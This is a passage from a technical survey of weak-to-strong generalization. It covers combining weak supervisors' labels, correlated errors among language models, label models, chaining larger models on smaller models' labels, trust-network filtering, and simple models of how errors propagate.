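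The experimenter can also keep every question and use the last column as soft labels. These labels give C's answer a probability of 93.3% when all three supervisors agree, but only 53.3% when A and B both disagree with C. Their mean squared error is 0.139, compared with 0.16 if every label gave C's answer a probability of 80%. So A and B improve the soft labels even though C's answer is always the more likely one.

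However, more accurate labels may not help the student much. The example assumes all questions are equally hard, but in practice supervisors tend to agree on easy questions, which the student may already be able to answer. In Jeon and colleagues' work, for instance, student models gained very little from starting with uncontested examples while the supervisors' weights stayed equal.

### When supervisors share mistakes

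Language models' errors are far from independent. Suppose A and B are still right 60% and 70% of the time, but both are wrong on 20% of questions instead of the 12% expected if their errors were independent. The accuracy of a majority vote of A, B and C then falls from 78.8% to 74%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli calculated φ, the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For k models, the number of independent votes they are worth is

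effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With an error correlation (φ) of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas a simulated panel with independent errors reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

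This study used the majority opinion of 100 people as the ground truth. Those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

Agreement still helped identify correct labels. The nine models were unanimous on about a third of the questions and right on 90.9% of these, compared with 63.1% of the rest. But if their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

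*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar loss from voting. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models in one collection of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across the paper's datasets, the overlap was greater for models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes. Supervisors of graded strength from one model family share a developer and an architecture, though their differences in size should reduce the overlap somewhat. Mixing families doesn't guarantee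 more varied errors, since the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the trend continues, pools of stronger supervisors will gain less from variety than pools of the small models used in today's experiments.

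### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A label model estimates each supervisor's reliability without access to correct labels, then uses the estimates to combine the supervisors' answers. Dawid and Skene introduced the idea in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied it to short programs that label data by rough rules. In its basic model, each example has a hidden correct answer and each program has a fixed accuracy. Fitting the model means finding the accuracies that make the observed labels most probable.

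Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, the paper that introduced FlyingSquid, give a shorter calculation. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a supervisor at chance has a = 0 and a perfect one has a = 1. If two supervisors' errors are independent, multiplying their values of a gives the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree. In the original example with independent errors:

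- A and B agree on 54% of questions, so a_A × a_B = 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08.
- A and C agree on 56%, so a_A × a_C = 0.12.
- B and C agree on 62%, so a_B × a_C = 0.24.

Solving for C gives a_C = √(0.12 × 0.24 / 0.08) = 0.6, so C is 80% accurate. The same equations give 60% for A and 70% for B. The equations would also hold if all three supervisors were wrong as often as they are right, so the method has to assume that the supervisors are better than chance on average.

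Shared mistakes can make this method fail. When A and B are both wrong on 20% of questions, they agree on 70% of questions instead of 54%. The extra agreement raises their estimated accuracies to 72.4% for A and 94.7% for B, and lowers C's to 63.4%. With log-odds weights based on these estimates, B outweighs A and C combined, so every label comes from B. Those labels are 70% accurate, while C's would have been 80% accurate.

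Results with real models vary widely. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgments of 11 to 20 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which is closer to a graded set of supervisors than most pools are. In identifying toxic comments, Dawid and Skene's method was 73.5% accurate and a majority vote 69.1%. In choosing the better of two answers, the method was only 55.1% accurate, while the vote reached 70.1%. In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly below the vote's 72.0%. Weighting the votes by the judges' measured accuracy raised the score only to 72.2%, so poor accuracy estimates were not the main problem there.

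A label model can instead include the causes of shared mistakes. Zhao and colleagues add hidden factors that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for longer answers. One version of their method was 74.9% accurate on the toxic comments and 77.9% on the paired answers. The method must also identify which factor represents quality. By default, it picks the one that accounts for most of what the judges have in common, which would be wrong if a shared bias influenced the judges more than quality did. A small set of human ratings can show which factor is the right one.

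Ratner and colleagues let users specify which sources depend on one another. But *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) shows that specifying plausible but wrong dependencies can also cause substantial errors.

### What the student inherits from each supervisor

Voting rules and label models are designed to produce accurate labels. Since the student copies some errors and filters out others, the most accurate labels may not produce the best student.

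Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of one to three billion parameters and students of seven to nine billion. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor's mistakes were to the student's. The students improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Controlling for differences in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a relationship in the same direction from a mathematical model.

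Goel and colleagues suggest that supervisors pass on knowledge the student lacks. As evidence, they report that a student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on ground truth got wrong. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the questions are yes-or-no. The researchers caution that they have not shown that dissimilarity causes the improvement.

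If it does, a weak supervisor with unusual mistakes may deserve more weight than its accuracy suggests. Li and Cai calculate the right weights for a student that is linear in its labels, with mean squared error as the measure of success (the "risk"). In the simplest case, the student is a projection: it fits the labels as closely as its fixed features allow and ignores the rest. When it learns from a pool with weights w that add up to 1,

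risk = A + Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ Γⱼₖ

Here A is the error the student would have if it trained on correct labels, and no longer a supervisor. Γⱼⱼ is the part of supervisor j's squared error that the student can represent and therefore inherits. For two different supervisors j and k, Γⱼₖ measures the overlap between their inherited errors, and is negative if those errors tend to cancel.

With one supervisor, the student's risk is A plus the inherited error. This explains the earlier example in which a supervisor error of 5 leads to a student error of either 3 or 6. In that example, A is 2, and the supervisor's error consists of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. If the student can represent only the direction with the smaller error, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3, below the supervisor's 5. If it can represent only the other direction, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6.

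The best weights for the student can also differ greatly from those that make the labels most accurate. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 10, of which the student inherits only 1. Another has a squared error of 4, all of it inherited, and their errors don't overlap. The most accurate mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 29% and the second 71%, and the student inherits an error of 2.1. With the best weights, 80% and 20%, it inherits only 0.8. Li and Cai prove that the error inherited from the most accurate mixture can be any number of times larger than the error inherited with the best weights.

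They also give a condition for adding another supervisor. The new supervisor helps if the overlap between its inherited error and that of the best existing mixture is smaller than the mixture's own inherited error. A supervisor whose inherited error has no overlap with the mixture's therefore helps, however weak it is, as long as its weight is small enough. A and B had no effect in the yes-or-no vote because a vote either changes or doesn't, whereas a numerical label can move slightly towards a weak supervisor's answer.

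These formulas apply when the student's features stay fixed, as when one trains only a final linear layer on a frozen model, and when every mixture uses the same training settings. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes its features, so the labels can affect which errors the student can represent, and supervisors can interact in ways the formulas leave out. The formulas also assume squared error, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy.

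Even a linear student may not be a projection. Suppose regularization makes a student halve every label it learns. If the correct answer is 1, training on correct labels makes the student answer 0.5, while training on a supervisor's incorrect label of 2 makes it answer 1. Li and Cai add a term to the formula to handle such cases.

The experiments use only synthetic data. In one set of artificial supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. The experiments do not establish how large the difference is for real supervisors.

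### Choosing weights with a few correct labels

The inherited errors depend on the correct answers, so unlabeled data may not be enough to find the best weights. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds that look the same without correct labels. Each example has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v.

| | First world | Second world |
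|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's label | 2u + z + v | 2u + z + v |
| Supervisor 2's label | −2u + z − v | −2u + z − v |
| Correct answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Best weights | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Supervisor 1 teaches the student 2u + z, and supervisor 2 teaches it −2u + z. Weights of 5/8 and 3/8 combine these into ½u + z, which has the right amount of u for the first world. Although supervisor 2 has a squared error of 11.25 in that world, compared with 3.25 for supervisor 1, adding it reduces the student's error from 4.25 to 2 because the two supervisors err in opposite directions on u.

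In the second world the supervisors swap places, so 3/8 and 5/8 are the best weights. Equal weights give the student an error of 2.25 in either world. No method of choosing weights without correct labels can guarantee a lower expected error in both.

A few correct labels are enough to choose between the two. When the student is linear, mixing labels has the same effect as mixing students, so the user can train one student per supervisor and then use the correct labels to decide how to mix the students' predictions. Li and Cai show that with m supervisors and n correct labels, imperfect weights add at most v(m − 1)/n to the expected error, where v is an upper bound on the average squared label. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, v is 1, so with three supervisors and 200 correct labels the added expected error is at most 0.01. This assumes enough unlabeled data to compare the students'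 predictions precisely. The number of correct labels needed does not grow with the size of the student. However, randomly chosen labels may miss rare kinds of question, and then they provide no information about which supervisor to trust on those.

The user could also train the student directly on the correct labels, without weak supervisors. According to Li and Cai's analysis, the supervisors are worth using when correct labels are scarce relative to the complexity of what the student has to learn, and when the best mixture of supervisors already captures most of it.

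A small set of correct labels can also help decide which supervisors to drop. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that calibrating a full panel of language-model judges usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate ones. Calibrating means adjusting the probabilities to match how often the answers are right. Kohli, by contrast, found that the majority vote of nine models became more accurate after removing any one of six particular models. That vote counted every model equally, so a model that mostly repeated the others' mistakes had as much influence as the best one.

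## Chaining: training each larger model on the previous one's labels

A chain repeats the same training step with a larger model each time. With models A, B, C and D in order of size, and D as the strong student, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune A on ground truth.
2. Use A to label new examples.
3. Fine-tune B on those labels, starting from B's pretrained weights.
4. Use B to label examples for C, and fine-tune C on them.
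5. Use C to label examples for D, and fine-tune D on them.

### Choices at each step

A chain can use new examples at every step or reuse the same ones. Burns and colleagues used new chess puzzles each time. Jeon and colleagues, who tested a chain as one of the baselines for RAVEN, reused their examples. The intermediate model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, then relabelled the same examples for the student. One of their language chains used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and then 7 billion parameters. Reusing examples saves data, but the intermediate model has already been trained on its supervisor's labels for them. If it has memorised some of those labels, it will pass on mistakes that it would not make on new examples. The risk is greater when models go through their training data several times, as the chess models of Burns and colleagues did.

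Labels can be hard or soft. If B assigns a 55% probability to a statement being true, a hard label tells C only that the statement is true, as it would if the probability were 99%. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and reward models but hard ones for chess.

Deciding when to stop training is harder without ground truth. Burns and colleagues fixed the amount of training in advance for chess (five passes through the data) and for reward models (one pass). On language tasks, they stopped when the student agreed best with the weak labels on examples held back from training. This rule needs no correct labels, but it favours imitation of the supervisor. Compared with training to the end, it raised PGR by roughly 5 percentage points, a third of the gain from stopping at the best moment. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mathematical analysis of small neural networks, describes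 the same pattern, in which a student with plenty of data overtakes its supervisor early on, then often falls back to the supervisor's accuracy or below. An intermediate model trained long enough to fall back this far adds nothing to the chain.

The experimenter can also filter the labels before each step. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. So if labels improve along a chain, a filter that helps at the first step may not help by the third.

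Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering out wrong labels can also leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student does badly on hard ones. They propose a two-stage method that improves both the labels and the questions. On two mathematical benchmarks, it raised PGR well above that of ordinary weak-to-strong training, reaching 1 for some models.

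### OpenAI's chains

When Burns and colleagues used direct transfer on chess, accuracy levelled off with students increasingly larger than their supervisor. When they used a chain of three steps through two intermediate model sizes, accuracy kept rising with student size, and the largest students gained the most.

They attribute this to how PGR varied with the size gap between the two models. In direct transfer on chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. Several small steps could therefore work better than one large step, provided the gains from each step carried over to the next.

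The language tasks did not show this pattern. PGR was above 0.2 even across the widest gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students, so a long step was no less efficient than a short one. In preliminary trials, chaining brought only small improvements. For reward models, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the two models were close in size, and chaining brought no improvement.

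On language tasks, Burns and colleagues got much better results from direct transfer with a self-training term added to the loss. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term made results slightly worse for smaller students, so it may not suit the short steps of a chain.

The models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. Some students of much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training than before it. PGR leaves out this starting point, so a chain can improve PGR on chess partly by reducing the student's existing ability less than direct transfer does.

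Later results are mixed. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), placing one intermediate model between a weak supervisor and Mistral-7B improved accuracy on a preference task. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, the chains did slightly worse than direct transfer.

### A chain of written answers

Unlike a chess move, which is little more than the answer itself, a written answer also has a style. A student may be meant to learn that style without the factual errors that come with it. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* tests this by teaching strong models to talk like a pirate.

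Four small chat models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and a Gemma model with about two billion parameters, answered questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B replied in pirate style that it was John Wayne, but the correct answer is Paul Newman. In each chain, GPT-3.5-turbo trained on one small model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini then trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The strong models received no instruction to talk like a pirate, so they could learn the style only from the training answers.

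GPT-4o graded the final student's answers to 100-question versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, scoring content and style separately from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the chain with two other methods. In the first, the strong model sees a few of the weak supervisor's answers in its prompt and answers the remaining questions in the same style, and the student trains on those new answers. In the second, the student trains on every question twice, once with the weak supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. The scores below are averages over the four weak supervisors.

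| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Answers rewritten by the strong model | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak and strong answers mixed | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The chain passed on the style well, but also the errors. According to the researchers, it protected the student somewhat more than training GPT-4o-mini directly on the weak answers, but the student still lost too much accuracy. The loss of accuracy varied with the weak supervisor. On TruthfulQA, the chain from Gemma scored 5.3 for content and the chain from Falcon only 2.9.

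One reason may be that the intermediate model becomes a poor supervisor. Before training, GPT-3.5-turbo could list words that rhyme with "instruct". After training on Falcon's answers, it answered the same request with a pirate greeting and a promise to find rhymes, but gave none. GPT-4o-mini then learned from answers like this one. Rewriting avoids the problem because the model that writes the new labels has not trained on the old ones.

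### Estimating which labels are correct

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter the labels at each step to reduce errors. A weak supervisor may give a wrong answer confidently, so its stated or calculated confidence can be misleading. They instead train a small network, which they call a neural trust function, to recognize correct answers from the supervisor's internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output).

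The method works as follows:

1. The supervisor answers questions with known answers, and the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the experimenter records the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the final token it generated.
3. The trust network learns to predict the mark from these activations. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.
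4. The supervisor labels the new questions, and the trust network scores every label.
5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The final token of the answer is a good place to take activations from because the model computes them there from the whole question and the whole answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared alternatives on chess using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Activations at the final token gave an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 at the last token of the question and 0.77 when averaged over all tokens of the answer. The supervisor's first layer gave 0.77 and its last layer gave 0.96.

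The filter adds little computation, since the supervisor has to produce the activations anyway when it labels a question. The main cost is the correctly labelled data for the trust network. These are the results on chess with different amounts:

| Puzzles with known answers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

The labelled data can come from a different set of questions than the student's training data, but the type of task has to match. Trust networks trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, had an average AUC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. A network trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. The method therefore suits users who have many correct labels for easier or better-studied questions of the same kind.

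The user also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept a fixed number in their main experiments. For multiple-choice questions, they set it to the number of correct labels from the supervisor, up to 2,000. A user without ground truth could not count the correct labels.

They also tested a more practical rule on chess. The user checks a small sample of labels against correct answers and chooses the lowest score threshold at which

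error rate in the sample + √(log(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ the highest acceptable error rate

Here n is the number of sample labels above the threshold, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the left-hand side. With a sample of 3,000 puzzles, δ at 0.1 and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the rule kept the top 474 labels. The square-root term was then 4.9 percentage points, so the rule allowed at most about 5% of those labels to be wrong. The same threshold kept 16.1% of a much larger set, with an error rate below 10%.

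However, the guarantee strictly holds only for a threshold chosen in advance, and this rule selects from thousands. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected for this, no threshold qualified. They suggest trying fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one half of the sample and checking it on the other.

### Results for a single step

Uzunoğlu and colleagues first tested the filter in direct transfer. One of their baselines, a simple form of pooling, kept only the questions on which two independent weak supervisors agreed, so it did not require correct labels to train a filter. They tested this baseline only on multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the same number of training examples for every method. OLMo2-1B labelled the data for the OLMo2 students, and Qwen3-0.6B did so for the Qwen3 students.

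| Student | No fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Two supervisors agree | Trust network | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
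| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Training only on labels that two weak models agreed on beat training on unfiltered labels for all three OLMo2 students and the two smallest Qwen3 students, but it was about a point worse for the three largest Qwen3 students. The likely reason is that two weak models tend to agree on easy questions. On the easy part of ARC, Qwen3-14B scored 97.4% with agreed labels and 96.7% with unfiltered labels, but on the hard part it scored 84.6% with agreed labels and 87.2% with unfiltered labels. This fits Shi and colleagues' warning about filters that leave out hard questions.

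The trust network beat both methods for every student. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of ground truth for five students, better for one and worse for two.

A much simpler filter did nearly as well for the Qwen3 students. Uzunoğlu and colleagues put five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt, then kept only the labels on which it was most confident. Qwen3-14B reached 86.5% with this filter, and each of the five Qwen3 students scored at most 0.6 points below its result with the trust network. The gap was larger for OLMo2-13B, which scored 80.9% with the trust network and 77.9% with the filter. A user with very few correct labels could try the worked examples first.

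The gains from filtering were smaller in mathematics. The students learned by reinforcement learning, with the weak supervisor's answers treated as correct, and were tested on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, the trust network raised Qwen3-4B from 19.6% to 22.0% and Qwen3-8B from 26.0% to 26.6%. Training on ground-truth answers gave 22.9% and 27.4%. A specialized judge with 72 billion parameters selected slightly better labels for Qwen3-4B, which reached 23.3%, but few users with such a judge would need a weak supervisor.

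In one case, training on a weaker model's answers helped only when the answers were filtered. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.8% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 43.0% after training on unfiltered answers from Gemma3-1B. After training on answers filtered by the trust network, it solved 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with ground truth.

### The chess chain

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built their chain with Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The pretrained models could rarely produce a valid move, so the first supervisor trained briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. It then solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles and then became the supervisor for the next size up. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

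| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from 0.6B, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct from 0.6B, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Direct from 8B, filtered | | | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The filtered chain beat unfiltered direct transfer by 10.1 points at the largest size. To separate the two causes, one can compare runs that differ only in chaining or only in filtering:

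| Student | Gain from chaining, unfiltered | Gain from chaining, filtered | Gain from filtering, direct | Gain from filtering, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 9.1 |

Filtering contributed more than chaining at every size. For the 14-billion-parameter student, filtering alone added 6 points, chaining alone added 1, and the two together added about 10. The gain from chaining grew with the length of the chain only when the labels were filtered.

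But the unfiltered chain had little room to improve the largest student, because direct transfer had already brought it to 38.1%, only 1.9 points below the ground-truth result. Chaining closed about half of that gap. Burns and colleagues' chess chains had much more room to improve on direct transfer, which had a PGR near zero with the smallest supervisors. The small gain from the unfiltered chain here therefore doesn't contradict their larger one.

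The filtered chain's PGR is 1.25, so the result for ground truth isn't really a ceiling in this experiment. The ground truth student learned from randomly chosen puzzles, while the filter chose puzzles from a larger set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran further tests of direct transfer that separate the choice of puzzles from the accuracy of the labels. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Puzzles | Labels | Test puzzles solved |
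|---|---|---|
| Random | Weak supervisor's | 38.1% |
| Random, but as easy as the filtered ones | Weak supervisor's | 35.9% |
| Random | Correct | 39.9% |
| Filtered | Correct | 43.6% |
| Filtered | Weak supervisor's | 44.1% |

With correct labels in both cases, training on the filtered puzzles led to a score 3.7 points higher than training on random ones. A fairer ceiling for filtered direct transfer is therefore 43.6%, which the student still slightly exceeded. The chain would need a separate test of this kind, because a different supervisor and trust network selected the puzzles for its last step.

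The filter favours easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the result for the largest student, because random puzzles of the same difficulty made it worse. Those random puzzles did help the smaller students, raising the 4-billion-parameter one from 27.0% to 29.7%. Another possible explanation is that the filtered examples push the student's internal features in more similar directions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured this effect but did not test whether it causes the improvement.

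The weak supervisor's labels did slightly better than the official answers on the filtered puzzles, although the two differed on only 4.7% of them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the disputed moves with Stockfish, a strong chess program, and found that many of the moves the dataset counted as wrong were at least as good as the official ones.

Their results also depend on the model family. When OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B on chess, filtering raised the score from 38.3% to 41.5%, but ground truth gave 54.5%. The chain used only Qwen3 models, so it is unclear whether the gains would accumulate in a family where each filtered step falls well short of ground truth.

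### Better supervision or more training

The 8-billion-parameter model is the strongest single supervisor available, so direct transfer from it is the strongest baseline for the chain. The filtered chain scored 48.2%, against 46.1% for this baseline. That 2.1-point lead is about half the chain's 4.1-point lead over direct transfer from the smallest model.

The rest may come from a difference in how much training the two supervisors had. Uzunoğlu and colleagues normally trained a chess supervisor on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter model in the chain had trained on 50,000 filtered puzzles and solved 40.1% of the test set. More training puzzles can make a large difference, since the 4-billion-parameter model solved 28.4% of the test set after training on 10,000 correct labels and 36.3% after 50,000. If the supervisor in the direct run had only the usual training, the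 chain may have done better because its last supervisor trained on more puzzles, rather than because it learned from a series of smaller models. Training the direct supervisor on 50,000 correct labels would settle this.

Confirming differences of one or two points would also require repeated training runs. The test set was large enough to detect a difference of less than a point between two particular students, but this doesn't show how much a student's score would change if the experimenters trained it again. They also reported each model's best score from three ways of generating moves, which makes small differences less certain.

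The final scores don't show how much more data of both kinds a filtered chain needs. Each supervisor has its own activations, so the experimenter has to train a new trust network at every step. The experimenter can reuse the same correctly labelled puzzles each time, because only the supervisor's answers to them change. With 50,000 puzzles for the trust networks and 10,000 for the first supervisor, the chain would use 60,000 correct labels. Qwen3-14B scored 40.0% when trained directly on 50,000 correct labels, so the chain would make much better use of a similar number.

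In exchange, it needs far more unlabeled puzzles. If the filter keeps 16.1% of them, as in the threshold test, the supervisor has to label about 310,000 puzzles to provide 50,000 for one student. Every later step needs a new set of that size if the data are to stay fresh. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for the chain because it has enough puzzles for this.

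## How errors grow or shrink along a chain

At each step of a chain, the student corrects some of its supervisor's mistakes and adds some of its own. Two simple models, one tracking scores along the chain and the other tracking mistakes, show how these changes add up over several steps.

### Scores along a chain

Within a chain, each step has its own PGR, which compares the student with the model that labelled its data and with its own ceiling. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives the student's score:

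aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + pₖ(cₖ − aₖ₋₁)

Here aₖ is the score of the student at step k, cₖ is its ceiling and pₖ is the PGR of that step. Suppose A scores 60%, and the ceilings of B, C and D are 70%, 80% and 90%.

| PGR of every step | B | C | D | Overall PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 81.25% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 0.49 |

The overall PGR compares D with A. It is higher than the PGR of any single step because D starts from C's score, which is already well above A's. Direct transfer from A would need a PGR above 0.71 or 0.49 to beat these chains.

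If no earlier student in the chain does worse than its supervisor, the chain's overall PGR is at least as high as the PGR of its last step. Direct transfer can therefore beat the chain only if D has a higher PGR when it learns from A than when it learns from C. This is unlikely on tasks like OpenAI's chess puzzles, where PGR fell as the gap between the models widened, but quite possible on language tasks, where it did not. Even then, the higher PGR may not be enough. In the unfiltered chess chain of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, direct transfer had a PGR of 0.94 and the chain's last step had 0.84, but the chain's final model still scored one point higher because its supervisor was much better than the first one.

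The last step also matters more than the others. D reaches 84.5% with step PGRs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but only 78.5% with the same values in reverse order. A high PGR helps less at the start of the chain because B cannot pass 70% however efficiently it learns.

This model takes the PGR of each step as given. But PGR depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes, and those change along the chain.

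### Repeated and new mistakes

On a yes-or-no question, a student can repeat its supervisor's mistake, or it can get a question wrong that the supervisor labelled correctly. Let h be the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats, and g the share of correct labels that the student gets wrong. The student's error rate is then

eₖ = h·eₖ₋₁ + g(1 − eₖ₋₁)

When there are more than two possible answers, a student can replace one wrong answer with another, so h has to include every supervisor mistake on which the student is also wrong.

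Suppose A is wrong on 40% of questions and g is 0.05 at every step.

| h | B | C | D | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 31.0% | 25.2% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.0% | 41.9% | 42.7% | 50.0% |

The resting point is the error rate at which the chain stops changing, because each student corrects exactly as many mistakes as it adds:

(1 − h)e = g(1 − e), so e = g / (1 − h + g)

The chain improves if A's error is above the resting point and gets worse if it is below. Researchers in model compression call this build-up of error an "error avalanche". Each step multiplies the error's distance from the resting point by h − g. When h is 0.7, that factor is 0.65, so B improves on A by 9 points but D improves on C by less than 4. However long this chain is, its error cannot fall below 14.3% unless h or g falls.

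New mistakes matter more as the labels get better. When 40% of the labels are wrong, a g of 0.05 adds 3 points of error, so the student has to correct 7.5% of its supervisor's mistakes to match the supervisor's accuracy. When only 10% are wrong, the same g adds 4.5 points, and the student has to correct 45%.

Anyone with a correctly labelled test set can measure h and g directly. For yes-or-no questions, one can also work them out from a published result that gives the supervisor's error e, the student's accuracy s and the share of questions m on which the two models agree:

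h = (m − s + e) / 2e

g = 1 − (m + s − e) / 2(1 − e)

According to the first formula, h is below one half whenever the student's agreement with its supervisor is lower than the student's own accuracy. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few cases where they added the self-training term to the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some of the supervisors' mistakes.

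In the same experiments, larger students repeated fewer of a given supervisor's mistakes, so h is probably higher when supervisor and student are close in size, as they are in a chain of small steps. In the example, three steps with an h of 0.7 bring the error down to 21.3%. Direct transfer with the same g would do better if its h were below about 0.46. So a chain can correct mistakes at every step and still end with a higher error than one large step.

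### Random and systematic mistakes

h depends mostly on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. A student with enough data discards random mistakes, so h equals g, and the error falls to g after one step, whatever it was before. A second step with the same g does not reduce it further. For systematic mistakes, h can be close to 1.

Most supervisors make both types of mistakes, and a chain passes on more of the easy-to-copy ones than the hard-to-copy ones. Suppose half of A's mistakes are hard to copy, so each student repeats 30% of them, and the other half are easy to copy, so each student repeats 95% of them. Suppose also that g is 0.05 and that all the new mistakes are hard to copy.

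| Model | Hard-to-copy mistakes | Easy-to-copy mistakes | Total error | Share the next student repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63% |
| B | 9.0% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 74% |
| C | 6.3% | 18.1% | 24.4% | 78% |
| D | 5.7% | 17.1% | 22.8% | |

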